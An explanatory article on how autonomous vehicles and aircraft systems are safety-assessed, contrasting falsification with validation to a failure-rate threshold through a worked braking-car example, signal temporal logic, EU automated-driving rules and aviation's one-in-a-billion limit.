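# Searching for failures and demonstrating a safety level: how autonomous systems are assessed in aviation and urban driving

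## Two questions to ask of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person choosing each action. Examples include driverless taxis and drones that steer themselves around other aircraft. Before one enters service, its maker and usually a regulator have to judge whether it is safe enough. Much of this safety assessment consists of running the system, in simulation or in the real world, and watching for behaviour that breaks a safety requirement.

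No assessor can test every situation. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, point out that road traffic can produce infinitely many situations, and conclude that absolute proof of safety is unattainable. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe other difficulties that apply to software-controlled machines in general. A requirement such as "do not collide with pedestrians" concerns the pedestrians as well as the car, so the assessor has to examine the car and its surroundings together. And by the time a system is mature enough to assess, its failures may be extremely rare.

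Assessors therefore use a limited number of runs to find out either whether the system fails in any situation or how often it will fail in the use its maker intends. Answering the first question does not answer the second, because a system with a known failure may fail rarely enough for a regulator to accept it, and one with no known failures may still fail too often.

### A car and a pedestrian

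A small invented example makes the difference concrete. Its figures are illustrative and come from no real vehicle.

A car is travelling along a city street at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane and stays there. The car covers 5 m in the 0.5 s before it reacts, then brakes at 6 m/s². The braking distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*, here 100/12, or 8.3 m, so the car needs 13.3 m in total to stop. The safety requirement is that it stops before it reaches the pedestrian.

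Pedestrians step out at distances ahead of the car that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 8 m, so roughly two in three step out between 32 and 48 m ahead.

In the field's terms, the car is the system under test. The pedestrian's distance is a disturbance, which is anything in the environment that a tester can vary. In a fuller simulation, the pedestrian's whole path and the noise in the car's sensors would also be disturbances. Each step-out is a scenario, a short sequence of actions and events around the system. The bell curve is the scenario distribution, a model of how often each scenario occurs in real use.

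Real streets are more complicated than this example. On January 23, 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. A model of that street would need to include the parked SUV, the child's running speed and the moment when the sensors could first detect the child. The example reduces all this to a single distance so that a reader can check every answer by hand.

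### Testing, falsification and formal verification

*Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016), an overview of existing techniques, defined three ways of comparing a system with a requirement, which Riedmaier and colleagues adapted to automated vehicles. In slightly simplified notation, *M* is the system or a model of it, *u* is a scenario with every value fixed, and *ψ* is the requirement. *U* is the set of all scenarios in the operational design domain (the places, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for). Φ(*M*, *u*) is the behaviour of the system in scenario *u*, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

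Testing is a check on a finite selection of scenarios, *Û*:

$$\text{check } \Phi(M,u) \models \psi \ \text{ for every } u \in \hat{U} \subseteq U$$

A tester who places the pedestrian at 20, 30, 40 and 50 m sees the vehicle stop safely each time. These results are correct, but they cover only those four distances.

Falsification is a search through the whole set for one scenario that breaks the requirement:

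$$\text{find } u \in U \ \text{ such that } \Phi(M,u) \not\models \psi$$

Such a scenario is a counterexample. Any distance below 13.3 m produces one, so a tester who keeps moving the pedestrian closer will soon find a collision, for example at 12 m.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the requirement holds everywhere:

$$\text{prove } \Phi(M,u) \models \psi \ \text{ for all } u \in U$$

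If *U* contained only distances of 15 m or more, the proof would take one line, because the car stops within 13.3 m, which is less than 15 m. The claim is false, and so cannot be proved, if *U* includes any distance below 13.3 m.

Kapinski and colleagues call the difference between testing and falsification "subtle". Both involve running the system and comparing the outcome with the requirement. But a tester reports on a given list of scenarios, whereas someone attempting falsification assumes that a fault exists and looks for it, often using the outcome of one run to choose the next.

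Neither activity can prove that a system is safe across its operational design domain, even if the system passes every test and the search finds no counterexample. This is partly because distance varies continuously and any set of runs covers only finitely many points, so that, as Kapinski and colleagues put it, "the system remains, almost everywhere, untested".

Formal verification would close that gap by proving that the counterexamples sought by falsification do not exist, but it is hard to apply to large systems. In 2016 Kapinski and colleagues knew of no mature tools that could handle detailed industrial models with physical behaviour such as engine dynamics. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. Assessors instead treat such systems as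 black boxes, feeding them inputs and observing the outputs without reasoning about their internals.

In this field, "falsification" means looking for faults in a machine, not faking data. Testers rely on the logic that a single contrary case refutes a universal claim. They share that logic with Karl Popper, but the term does not refer to his doctrine that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation.

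"Verification" and "validation" are easier to confuse. Corso and colleagues follow a usage in which verification means proving that a system meets its requirements, and validation means making sure that it fulfils its purpose in the environment where it will operate. The software-testing textbook by Pezze and Young likewise describes validation as comparing the product with people's actual needs. Suppose the specification requires the car to stop within 14 m from 10 m/s. The car stops in 13.3 m, which meets the specification, but it still hits a pedestrian who steps out 12 m ahead. Validation should reveal this problem, which verification against that specification would miss.

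Falsification can serve both verification and validation. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) stress-test collision-avoidance software for ships. They note that writers on verification class falsification as verification by simulation, while writers on black-box methods class it as a goal of validation. They treat it as support for both, which seems right, because the collision at 12 m breaks a formal requirement and also reveals a danger in use. Validation to a threshold has a more specific aim, which is to show, with stated confidence, that the failure rate in the intended use is below a set limit.

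### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

These definitions do not distinguish common scenarios from rare ones. A pedestrian at 12 m and a pedestrian at 2 m are both counterexamples. Corso and colleagues add a probability model and define three tasks. They write **x** for a sequence of disturbances over time, *p*(**x**) for its probability density under the scenario distribution, and *f*(**x**) for the resulting course of events. They write *f*(**x**) ∉ *ψ* when that course of events breaks the requirement.

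Falsification keeps its earlier meaning, and needs no probabilities:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Most-likely failure analysis is a search for the failure with the highest probability density:

$$\underset{\mathbf{x}}{\arg\max}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

For the car, the bell curve rises from 0 to 40 m, so failures are most likely just below 13.3 m. About four in five happen between 10 m and 13.3 m. The most likely failure need not be the worst. If the pedestrian steps out at 13 m, the car has almost stopped when it hits them, at 2 m/s. A pedestrian who steps out at 5 m is hit at the full 10 m/s because the car has not begun to brake, but step-outs around that distance are nearly fifty times rarer than those around 13 m.

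Failure probability estimation adds up all the failures, each weighted by how often it occurs:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not, so its expected value is the probability of failure in a scenario drawn from the scenario distribution. The stopping distance of 13.3 m is 26.7 m, or 3.33 standard deviations, below the mean. In a normal distribution, the probability of falling below that point is 0.00043, so the system fails in about one of every 2,300 step-outs.

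That figure is per step-out, and a regulator may well want one per hour. The conversion depends on how often pedestrians step out in front of the car. At 4.3 failures in 10,000 step-outs, the car fails less than once in a million hours only if step-outs occur less than once in about 430 hours of driving.

All three answers are easy to find when there is only one distance and one curve. In a realistic simulation, disturbances unfold over time, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, as Stanford AI Lab explains in an overview of the same three tasks. Assessors then need search algorithms for falsification and have to estimate the failure probability from samples, using special methods when failures are rare.

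### What a counterexample settles

In practice, according to Corso and colleagues, people deem a system safe on either of two grounds. They have explored the possible disturbances adequately and found no failure, or they have found the failure probability to be below an acceptable threshold. Each ground belongs to a different claim. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write both claims as formulas. With *X* for the set of all scenarios, the claim that a system never fails is

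$$\forall x \in X:\ x \text{ is safe}$$

and the claim that it fails rarely enough is

$$P_{\text{fail}} < \theta$$

where *θ* is the acceptance threshold, the highest failure rate at which the system may go into service. He and colleagues argue for aiming at the probabilistic claim. Proving the universal one for a complex system takes enormous computation and tends to force overly conservative assumptions, and to their knowledge nobody has yet established that an automated vehicle will drive in the real world without any crash.

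A single counterexample, such as one collision at 12 m, refutes the universal claim, however many safe stops the car makes. The same collision is almost no evidence for or against the probabilistic claim. Suppose two other streets have the same mean distance of 40 m, but the standard deviation is 5 m on the first and 10 m on the second. The car fails at every distance below 13.3 m on both streets, yet the failure probability is about 5 in 100 million on the first and about 4 in 1,000 on the second. A tester who knows only that the car fails at 12 m cannot tell which street it is on, and so cannot tell whether it fails less than once in a million hours.

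This holds for a counterexample found by deliberate search. A failure in ordinary use is different because ordinary use samples the scenario distribution. If a fleet has a failure in its first 100 hours of representative driving, a failure rate of one in a million hours becomes hard to believe, because the chance of a failure that early would be only about 1 in 10,000.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system has none or that its failure rate is low. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, so failures may remain outside that part. The search also does not give a failure rate, because the tester or the search algorithm chose the scenarios for their difficulty and not for how often they occur. Corso and colleagues say that confidence in a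 system grows as more sampling turns up no failure, but Stanford AI Lab lists how much it grows among the questions that still need work.

Waymo's school-bus problem provides both kinds of evidence about one fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how, in certain circumstances, Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out would set off again too early. Waymo said it had finished updating the software on all affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*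 (2026).

These incidents show that the cars do not always wait for a stopped school bus. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. By its own comparison, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But the crash figures leave out a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone, so neither the low crash rate nor the school-bus incidents refute the other.

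### What a record without failures shows

A record without failures can support a claim about a rate, provided that the trials are representative. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

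For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* trials without a failure, an assessor can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/*n*. This means that if the true probability were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use it to check reports of zero complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for values of *n* above 30. By this rule, the risk could still be as high as 6% after 50 operations without a complication.

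For the braking car, 1,000 representative step-outs without a collision would give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, seven times the true figure of 4.3 in 10,000. The car has about a 65% chance of producing such a record. Lowering the bound to 4.3 in 10,000 takes about 7,000 step-outs without a collision, but in that many the car would hit three people on average, and it has only a one-in-twenty chance of hitting no one. A system therefore has to be a good deal safer than the limit to have much chance of demonstrating that it meets the limit this way.

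Strict limits on the failure rate also take many hours of operation to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, an assessor needs about three million hours without a failure, which is equivalent to a thousand vehicles driving day and night for four months.

This all depends on the trials being independent draws from the conditions of real use. He and colleagues warn that assessors can underestimate the risk if the simulated scenarios differ from reality, and even a small difference can be enough. Suppose a tester simulates 10,000 step-outs at distances between 15 and 60 m, a range that contains more than 99% of the step-outs in the example, and every run ends in a safe stop. The formula then gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is lower than the car's actual failure probability because the car fails only at distances outside the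 tested range.

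## Defining failure and the scenarios that count

In that simulation, choosing 15 m as the nearest distance settled the result before the first run. An assessor has to make similar choices before any test begins, defining failure precisely enough for a computer to check thousands of runs and deciding which scenarios to test. Estimating a failure rate also requires saying how often each scenario occurs.

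### Requirements that a computer can check

Engineers often write requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time, because a program cannot evaluate an instruction such as "keep a safe distance from other aircraft". Signal temporal logic (STL) is commonly used for machines whose behaviour can be measured in quantities such as speed and distance. An STL formula starts from simple comparisons, such as "the distance is at least 500 feet", and joins them with ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not"). It also has operators for time, chiefly □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), which can include a time limit.

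Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation: two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. With *d*ₕ and *d*ᵥ for the horizontal and vertical separation in feet, this becomes

$$\Box_{[0,\infty]}\ \neg\,(d_h < 500 \ \land\ d_v < 100)$$

A run that breaks this requirement contains a near mid-air collision, which collision-avoidance systems are meant to prevent. This happens only when two aircraft are too close both vertically and horizontally at the same time. One aircraft may therefore pass 150 feet directly above another, or two may fly at the same height a mile apart, without breaking the requirement.

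The time limit in a requirement also affects which runs count as failures. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the requirement that a simulated car's speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. One run satisfies this requirement because the speed peaks at 119.6 within that time, even though it passes 120 shortly afterwards. If the engineers wanted the car never to exceed 120, their formula is wrong.

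Some requirements, such as "the car eventually reaches its destination," cannot fail in any single run, because a car that has not arrived yet may still do so. Corso and colleagues call this a liveness property, and contrast it with a safety property, which requires that some bad event never happens and which one counterexample can refute. Adding a deadline makes it possible for the requirement to fail in a single run. For example, a car fails if it has not come within 10 feet of its goal after 100 seconds.

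### Robustness: how close a run came to failing

A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish a narrow escape from an uneventful run. STL also has a numerical measure, called robustness, that does. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the rules for computing it. The robustness of "*v* is at least *ε*" is *v* − *ε*. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, because the requirement must hold at every moment.

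The aircraft requirement says that the two are not both too close, which is the same as saying that at every moment they are at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. Its robustness is therefore

$$\rho = \min_t\ \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\ d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

Here is an invented encounter, sampled at four moments:

| Moment | *d*ₕ (ft) | *d*ᵥ (ft) | *d*ₕ − 500 | *d*ᵥ − 100 | Larger of the two |
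|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 60 | 1,500 | −40 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 400 | −10 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 130 | −100 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 180 | 700 | 80 | 700 |

The lowest value in the last column is 30, so the aircraft passed the test by 30 feet. If the vertical separation at the third moment had been 90 feet, the robustness would have been −10 and the run would have been a counterexample.

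For the braking car, robustness is the pedestrian's distance minus the 13.3 m the car needs to stop. It is +0.7 m for a step-out at 14 m and −1.3 m for one at 12 m, where the car cannot stop in time. A tester who tries 40, 20 and 14 m gets 26.7, 6.7 and 0.7 m, and can see which way to move the pedestrian next. Pass-or-fail results would not show this, because the car passes all three tests. Search algorithms for falsification therefore often minimise robustness.

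The number does not measure harm. A pedestrian at 5 m scores −8.3 and one at 2 m scores −11.3, but the car hits both at its full 10 m/s. The number also mixes units and scales. Thirty feet of spare height counts the same as thirty feet of spare horizontal distance, and Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the result. Rescaling the quantities helps only if the tester knows their ranges in advance.

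Another problem is that the result of one test run may not hold for similar scenarios. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, point out that testers often assume that a small change in a scenario produces a small change in the outcome. This is true of braking distances but may not be true of software that recognises pedestrians in camera images, because a minor change in the input can make it misclassify an object.

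The margin is only as good as the requirement it is based on. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 99 runs in which a car driven by Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, encountered a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossing away from a crosswalk. The car hit the person in 78 runs. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car reached the crossing point first. Those 15 runs pass if the requirement is "never collide". An assessor who expects the car to give way would need a different requirement, which those runs would fail.

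### From a sentence to a test case

Once there is a requirement, the tester needs scenarios to check it in. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) noticed that engineers need incompatible kinds of scenario description, because experts discussing hazards at the start of a project need plain language, whereas a test rig needs an exact value for every parameter. They proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail, which most of the field now uses.

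A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps into the lane of an approaching car". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. In the running example, the car's speed is 10 m/s and the pedestrian's distance might range from 0 to 70 m. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example a distance of 12 m. Only concrete scenarios can be run, and a logical scenario with a continuous range contains infinitely many of them.

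A logical scenario must state conditions that a verbal description leaves implicit. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck round a bend on a motorway, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. Their definition also allows, but does not require, a probability distribution for each parameter.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers using these definitions wanted to state relations between road users, such as a parked van hiding a pedestrian until the last second, without listing ranges of values. Software would then find values that fit. This kind of description is now called an abstract scenario and sits between the functional and logical levels. OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard language for writing abstract scenarios, appeared in 2022.

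The same paper found that "concrete scenario" had come to mean either the starting conditions of a run or the complete course of events. The difference matters for a counterexample, because whether a starting condition such as "a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead" leads to a collision depends on the car. A car that began braking after 0.25 s instead of 0.5 s would stop in 10.8 m and miss the pedestrian.

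A city street also contains much more than one pedestrian. To keep descriptions orderly, Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended to cities a scheme that German researchers had developed for motorways. Its layers are:

1. the road network and permanent traffic guidance, such as markings and signs
2. roadside structures, such as buildings and street lamps
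3. temporary changes to the first two, such as roadworks
4. dynamic objects, such as vehicles, pedestrians and animals
5. environmental conditions, such as light, rain and ice
6. digital information, such as the current state of a traffic light

The boundaries between the layers take some learning. A falling tree belongs to layer 4, but once it lies across the road it belongs to layer 3. The double-parked SUV in the Santa Monica collision would go in layer 4 with the child, because the scheme counts stationary vehicles as dynamic objects. Separating the layers helps a team see quickly which conditions its tests need. For example, it can leave out the weather if it tests only route planning, but must include it when testing cameras.

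### Where scenarios come from

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, names two sources of scenarios. In a knowledge-based approach, experts systematically work out what could go wrong. In a data-based approach, analysts extract scenarios from traffic recordings or accident records. The regulation asks manufacturers for ordinary scenarios, critical scenarios and scenarios in which a component fails. It lists a pedestrian crossing inside a crosswalk and one crossing outside it as separate events. The Autoware tests show why this distinction is useful, since the same software hit nobody in the tests at a crosswalk.

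Both sources leave gaps. Neurohr and colleagues argued in 2020 that experts cannot think through every combination of circumstances, and that no method guarantees a complete list. Recordings only capture what happened where and when they were made, so the analyst has to argue that those places resemble the ones where the vehicle will drive. Many teams have experts define the types of scenario and take the numbers from recordings. The EU regulation sensibly adds that the values used for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already observed.

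Collecting all this is too much for one company. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, name four shared databases: Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. Each tends to cover a limited region and use its own format. The European research project SUNRISE built a common interface for searching several of them at once.

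A large database does not make a good test set, and de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, reviewed the measures that help an assessor judge one. They sort them into six kinds, which the braking example can illustrate:

| Measure | What it describes | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a description contains everything the test needs | The car's speed as well as the pedestrian's distance |
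| Criticality | How dangerous the situation is | 1.2 s to impact at 12 m, 4 s at 40 m |
| Coverage | How much of the operational design domain the set addresses | The share of the 0–70 m range that the tests have reached |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ from each other | 12 and 40 m differ more than 12 and 13 m |
| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs | Step-outs per hour, and the bell curve of distances |
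| Complexity | How demanding the scenario is | More pedestrians, rain, a parked van |

None of these has a single agreed formula, and several depend on the system under test. For example, a scenario description needs to include the colour of the car in front only if the tested vehicle's behaviour might depend on colour. Low coverage can mean that the testers missed something, or just that they left out combinations that don't occur, such as rain inside a tunnel. This is one reason to be careful about using coverage to decide when to stop testing.

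Criticality and exposure matter most for the choice between falsification and validation to a threshold, because they favour different scenarios. A pedestrian stepping out at 12 m is the more critical case, while one stepping out at 40 m is more common. An assessor looking for a counterexample wants the more critical kind, but one estimating a failure rate needs to know the exposure of both. Because distance is continuous, the probability that a pedestrian steps out at exactly 12 m is zero. Analysts therefore count encounters per hour for a type of scenario and use a probability density for the values within it.

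### Collisions that a system could have avoided

So far every collision has counted as a failure. Regulators often ask for less, since no car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out one metre ahead. The EU regulation draws a line in point 1.4.2 of Part 1 of its Annex III. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed, and requires the vehicle to avoid the collision when

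$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here *v* is the relative speed and *β* is the maximum deceleration, which the regulation assumes to be 6 m/s² for most vehicles. The time needed to start emergency braking, *ρ*, is 0.1 s (*ρ* does not denote robustness here). The time the brakes take to build up to full force, *τ*, is 0.3 s. Multiplying the right-hand side by *v* turns the first term into the braking distance, *v*²/2*β*, and the others into the distance covered before the brakes take full effect. A build-up lasting *τ* adds about as much distance as not braking at all for half that time.

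At a relative speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, this gives

$$\frac{16.7}{2 \times 6} + 0.1 + \frac{0.3}{2} = 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 \text{ s}$$

The regulation gives a vehicle with standing passengers more leeway when another vehicle cuts in, because hard braking would throw them over. It assumes the vehicle brakes at only 2.4 m/s², which raises the limit at 60 km/h to 3.63 s.

In the running example, at 10 m/s, the limit is 1.08 s, or 10.8 m. The car needs 13.3 m, entirely because it reacts more slowly. Step-outs between 10.8 and 13.3 m therefore lead to collisions that the rule requires the car to avoid, and these make up about 69% of its failures. The remaining 31% happen nearer than 10.8 m and do not breach the rule. Counting only the avoidable collisions lowers the failure probability from 4.3 to 3.0 in 10,000 step-outs, so readers can learn little from a failure rate unless they know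 which collisions it includes.

That calculation assumes that the rule applies to the pedestrian, which the wording leaves in some doubt. Point 1.4.2 begins by mentioning pedestrians who can start to cross the street, and *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) takes it to cover them. But a later sentence requires compliance only for road users who cut in, and only if they were visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. The regulation measures time from when a vehicle or cyclist is more than 30 cm into the lane, but gives no starting point for a pedestrian. The figures above assume that the pedestrian was visible for 0.72 s and that timing starts at the step. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) had already criticised the draft's 30 cm condition as arbitrary because it excludes common dangerous situations.

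The consolidated text of March 2026 still contains the equation and its conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed only a diagram and a clause about suppliers in Annex III. It also added an annex on automated valet parking, where vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h. The equation does not apply there, and the vehicle must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path.

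Point 1.4.3 adds a stricter rule for pedestrians who cross in front of the vehicle. On urban and rural roads, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. The text sets no minimum distance. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The table applies each rule to the braking car, assuming its conditions hold.

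| Step-out distance | Speed at impact | Equation in 1.4.2 | Unobstructed pedestrian | Obstructed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m | 2 m/s | Breached | Breached | Met (slowed by 29 km/h) |
| 12 m | 4 m/s | Breached | Breached | Met (slowed by 22 km/h) |
| 11 m | 5.3 m/s | Breached | Breached | Breached (slowed by 17 km/h) |
| 5 m | 10 m/s | Not breached | Breached | Breached (not slowed) |

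The collision at 5 m is excusable under the equation but breaches both of the other rules. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* objects that a reduction of 20 km/h seems physically impossible in some scenarios. The objection is correct for braking, because even with the regulation's own reaction and braking figures, a car at 10 m/s would need at least about 9.2 m to slow by that much.

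But the equation takes the car's speed as given, even though the car chose that speed. At 5 m/s the car in the example stops in 4.6 m, so most of the collisions that were unavoidable at 10 m/s would not happen. Whether a collision was avoidable therefore depends on when the assessment starts, and an assessor who starts at the step-out will never fault a car for driving too fast past a row of parked vans. The stricter rules in 1.4.3 make more sense if read as requiring cars to slow down in advance, although, according to the same paper, regulators give little concrete guidance on what speed suits which street.

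UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a different criterion. It requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One method in de Gelder and colleagues' review treats a parameter value as foreseeable if it lies in the range that contains 99% of the distribution. For the pedestrian's distance, the central 99% runs from 19.4 to 60.6 m. The car stops safely everywhere in that range, so it has no foreseeable failures by this test, although it hits one pedestrian in every 2,300. A 99% range can exclude every failure of interest when those failures are much rarer than 1%.

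### How much the scenario distribution matters

Two streets can share the same counterexamples and have very different failure rates, so an assessor who gets the scenario distribution slightly wrong can be badly wrong about the rate. Suppose the standard deviation of the pedestrian's distance is 10 m, not 8 m, which puts the stopping distance only 2.67 standard deviations below the mean:

$$P(d < 13.3) = 0.00043 \ \text{ for } 8 \text{ m}, \qquad 0.0038 \ \text{ for } 10 \text{ m}$$

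The failure probability is about nine times higher. Every counterexample remains valid despite the error, because falsification doesn't use probabilities. The avoidability limit also stays at 10.8 m, but the share of failures that the car should have avoided falls from 69% to 54%, because more pedestrians step out very close to the car.

To validate a system to a threshold, the assessor has to estimate the distribution from data, with some error. With 30 observed step-outs, an estimated standard deviation of 8 m is compatible with a true value of 10 m. With 1,000, the 95% confidence interval narrows to roughly 7.65 to 8.35 m. The failure probability could still be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7 in 10,000, even if the assessor knows the mean exactly and is right that the distribution is a bell curve.

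The bell curve is the weakest part of that. Among 1,000 observed step-outs, the expected number below 13.3 m is 0.43, so most data sets of that size contain none. The data describe the middle of the curve well but provide almost no information about the end where the car fails, so the assessor assumes a shape for it. De Gelder and colleagues describe methods that derive the shape from the data, but these need more data and work poorly with many parameters at once. To simplify the task, analysts often assume that the parameters are independent, for instance that pedestrians step out at the same distances in rain as in sunshine.

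Op den Camp and de Gelder nevertheless favour collecting such statistics. They propose to estimate a vehicle's risk by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the probability of a crash in it and the harm that crash would cause, then summing the results over the whole operational design domain. An error in the exposure of a dangerous scenario therefore makes the total wrong too. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the database indicates, the estimated risk from step-outs is half the true risk, even if the simulation of the car is perfectly accurate.

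## How aviation sets its failure thresholds and shows they are met

Aviation regulators start from a list of things that can go wrong with the aircraft. The manufacturer grades each failure by its consequences and has to show that more severe failures are less likely. The strictest limit is one failure per billion flight hours. That rate is too low to confirm by flying the aircraft, so most of the evidence comes from analysing the design.

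### From minor to catastrophic

In the United States, rule 25.1309 covers the systems of large aeroplanes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to comply with it in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives nearly identical guidance in AMC 25.1309, in the part of its rules that opens with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

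Both agencies grade failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aeroplane, such as having no brakes on landing, caused by one or more failures or errors. A cracked pipe is a failure that might contribute to this loss of braking.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Term for the allowed probability | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
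| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

These limits are order-of-magnitude values. For the two strictest, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit, because data on how often components fail are rarely precise. Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor conditions.

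To get a probability per flight hour, the analyst usually divides the probability of the failure condition on a typical flight by the length of the flight. This would make a system that matters only during landing look safer than it is. If such a system fails catastrophically on one landing in 100 million, dividing by a ten-hour flight gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. The FAA therefore has the analyst divide by one hour in such cases, however long the flight. The result is then 10⁻⁸, which does not meet the limit.

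### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. It decided that a new aeroplane should do no worse:

$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7} \text{ severe accidents per flight hour from systems}$$

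This limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions together, so nobody could tell whether an aeroplane met it until somebody had analysed every system and added up the results. To avoid this, the authority assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour for each condition}$$

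Engineers can now check one failure condition without waiting for the rest. But meeting each limit ensures the overall target only if the aeroplane has no more than the assumed hundred catastrophic conditions, a number EASA says was chosen "arbitrarily". An aeroplane with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a severe accident caused by its systems once in a million hours, as often as 1960s aeroplanes had severe accidents from all causes.

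The FAA describes an extremely improbable condition as one that is not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. In a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 50,000 hours, or 50 million hours in all, a condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.05 times on average, which fits the description. A hundred such conditions would produce five accidents on average. In practice most conditions should be well below the limit, and the FAA says its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

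According to the FAA, a calculated result of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. This rule is sensible because, if the calculation were right, the fleet in the example would have only about a 5% chance of ever experiencing the failure condition.

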